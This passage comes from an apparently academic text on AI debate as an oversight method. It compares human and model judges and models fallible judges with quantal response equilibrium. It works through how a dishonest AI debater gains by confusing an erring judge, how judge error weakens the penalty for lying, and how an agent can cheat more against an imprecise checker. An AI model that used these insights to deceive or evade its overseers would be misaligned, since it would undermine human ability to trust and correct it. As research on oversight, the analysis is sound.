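Khan and colleagues found signs that people and models differ in what persuades them. In a tournament with model judges, one version of Claude 2.1 earned a rating 139 points higher than one version of GPT-3.5. Their rating formula,

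$$\Pr[\text{debater 1 wins}] = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}},$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the debaters' ratings, turns that gap into a win rate of 69%. With human judges, the two models produced very similar results.

Models also don't consistently judge better or worse than people. In Khan and colleagues' main comparison, people reached 88% accuracy with debate and the best model judge reached 76%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, models imitating particular kinds of people reached 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. A laboratory that uses a model in place of human judges therefore has to compare the model's verdicts with people's on the task in question, and repeat the comparison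 after the debaters have trained against it.

### A judge who makes mistakes

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced, replaces the perfect best response with a fallible one. Better options are more likely to be chosen, but worse ones always have some chance. In the most common version, a player chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr[a] = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}}.$$

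Here $u(a)$ is the expected payoff from $a$, given how the other players behave, and the sum covers all available actions. The parameter $\lambda$ measures precision. At $\lambda = 0$ the player chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the choice approaches a best response. In equilibrium, every player correctly predicts how the others behave, including how often they make mistakes.

Suppose a judge earns 1 for picking the true answer and 0 for picking the false one. After the debate, she believes with probability $b$ that answer A is true. Her expected payoff is $b$ from picking A and $1-b$ from picking B, so

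$$\Pr[\text{A}] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(2b-1)}}.$$

The table uses $\lambda = 4$.

| Her belief in A | Perfect judge picks A | Erring judge picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 60% |
| 75% | 100% | 88% |
| 95% | 100% | 97% |

Suppose A is true and a debater is defending B. Lowering the judge's belief in A from 95% to 55% doesn't help this debater against a perfect judge, but it raises its chance of winning against the erring judge from 3% to 40%. A dishonest debater that cannot convince the judge of B therefore has a reason to confuse her. The honest debater also has a reason to keep adding evidence even when the judge already favors A.

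The judge's mistakes also weaken the penalty for lying. Suppose two truthful debaters each win half the time, and a lie leaves the judge 75% sure of the truth. Lying then lowers a debater's chance of winning by 50 percentage points with the perfect judge, but by only 38 with the erring one. If the lie were worth 0.4 of a win to the debater for some reason outside the debate, the debater would tell the truth to the first judge and lie to the second.

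As long as the erring judge reacts only to the transcript, she is simply a fixed rule with some randomness, and a debate rewarded by her verdict is still zero-sum. Her mistakes have a different effect if she is a player. Take the version of the trust-or-check game in which undetected cheating pays the agent 3, so that the judge has to check two thirds of the time to keep the agent indifferent. If she chooses with $\lambda = 4$ while the agent still plays a best response, she checks that often only if checking has a clear advantage. If the agent cheats with probability $q$, checking earns her $2q-1$ more than trusting, so

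$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(2q-1)}} = \frac{2}{3},$$

which gives $q \approx 0.59$. The agent cheats more often than the half of the time in the Nash equilibrium, and the judge's average payoff falls from 1.5 to about 1.36.

Nobody has fitted this model to the debate studies above, and their results don't clearly support it. Judges were more accurate when they were more confident, as the model predicts, but a perfect judge with incomplete information would show the same pattern. Khan and colleagues recorded a clearer sign of faulty choice. Some judges meant to pick one answer and accidentally picked the other. These slips caused 4% of the wrong verdicts in debates, or about one debate in 200. Most mistakes came earlier, when judges formed their beliefs.

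Random mistakes are fairly easy to reduce by asking several people. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six verdicts on a question and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had seen a separately generated debate, so part of the gain may have come from averaging out weak arguments instead of human errors. Carro and colleagues found that discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

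Asking more people does not help when an argument misleads nearly everyone, and training debaters to win encourages them to find such arguments. Judges who choose more precisely can also do worse. If a false argument leads a judge to give the true answer a 25% chance of being right, she picks it 12% of the time at precision $\lambda = 4$, and never if she always picks the answer she thinks is more likely.
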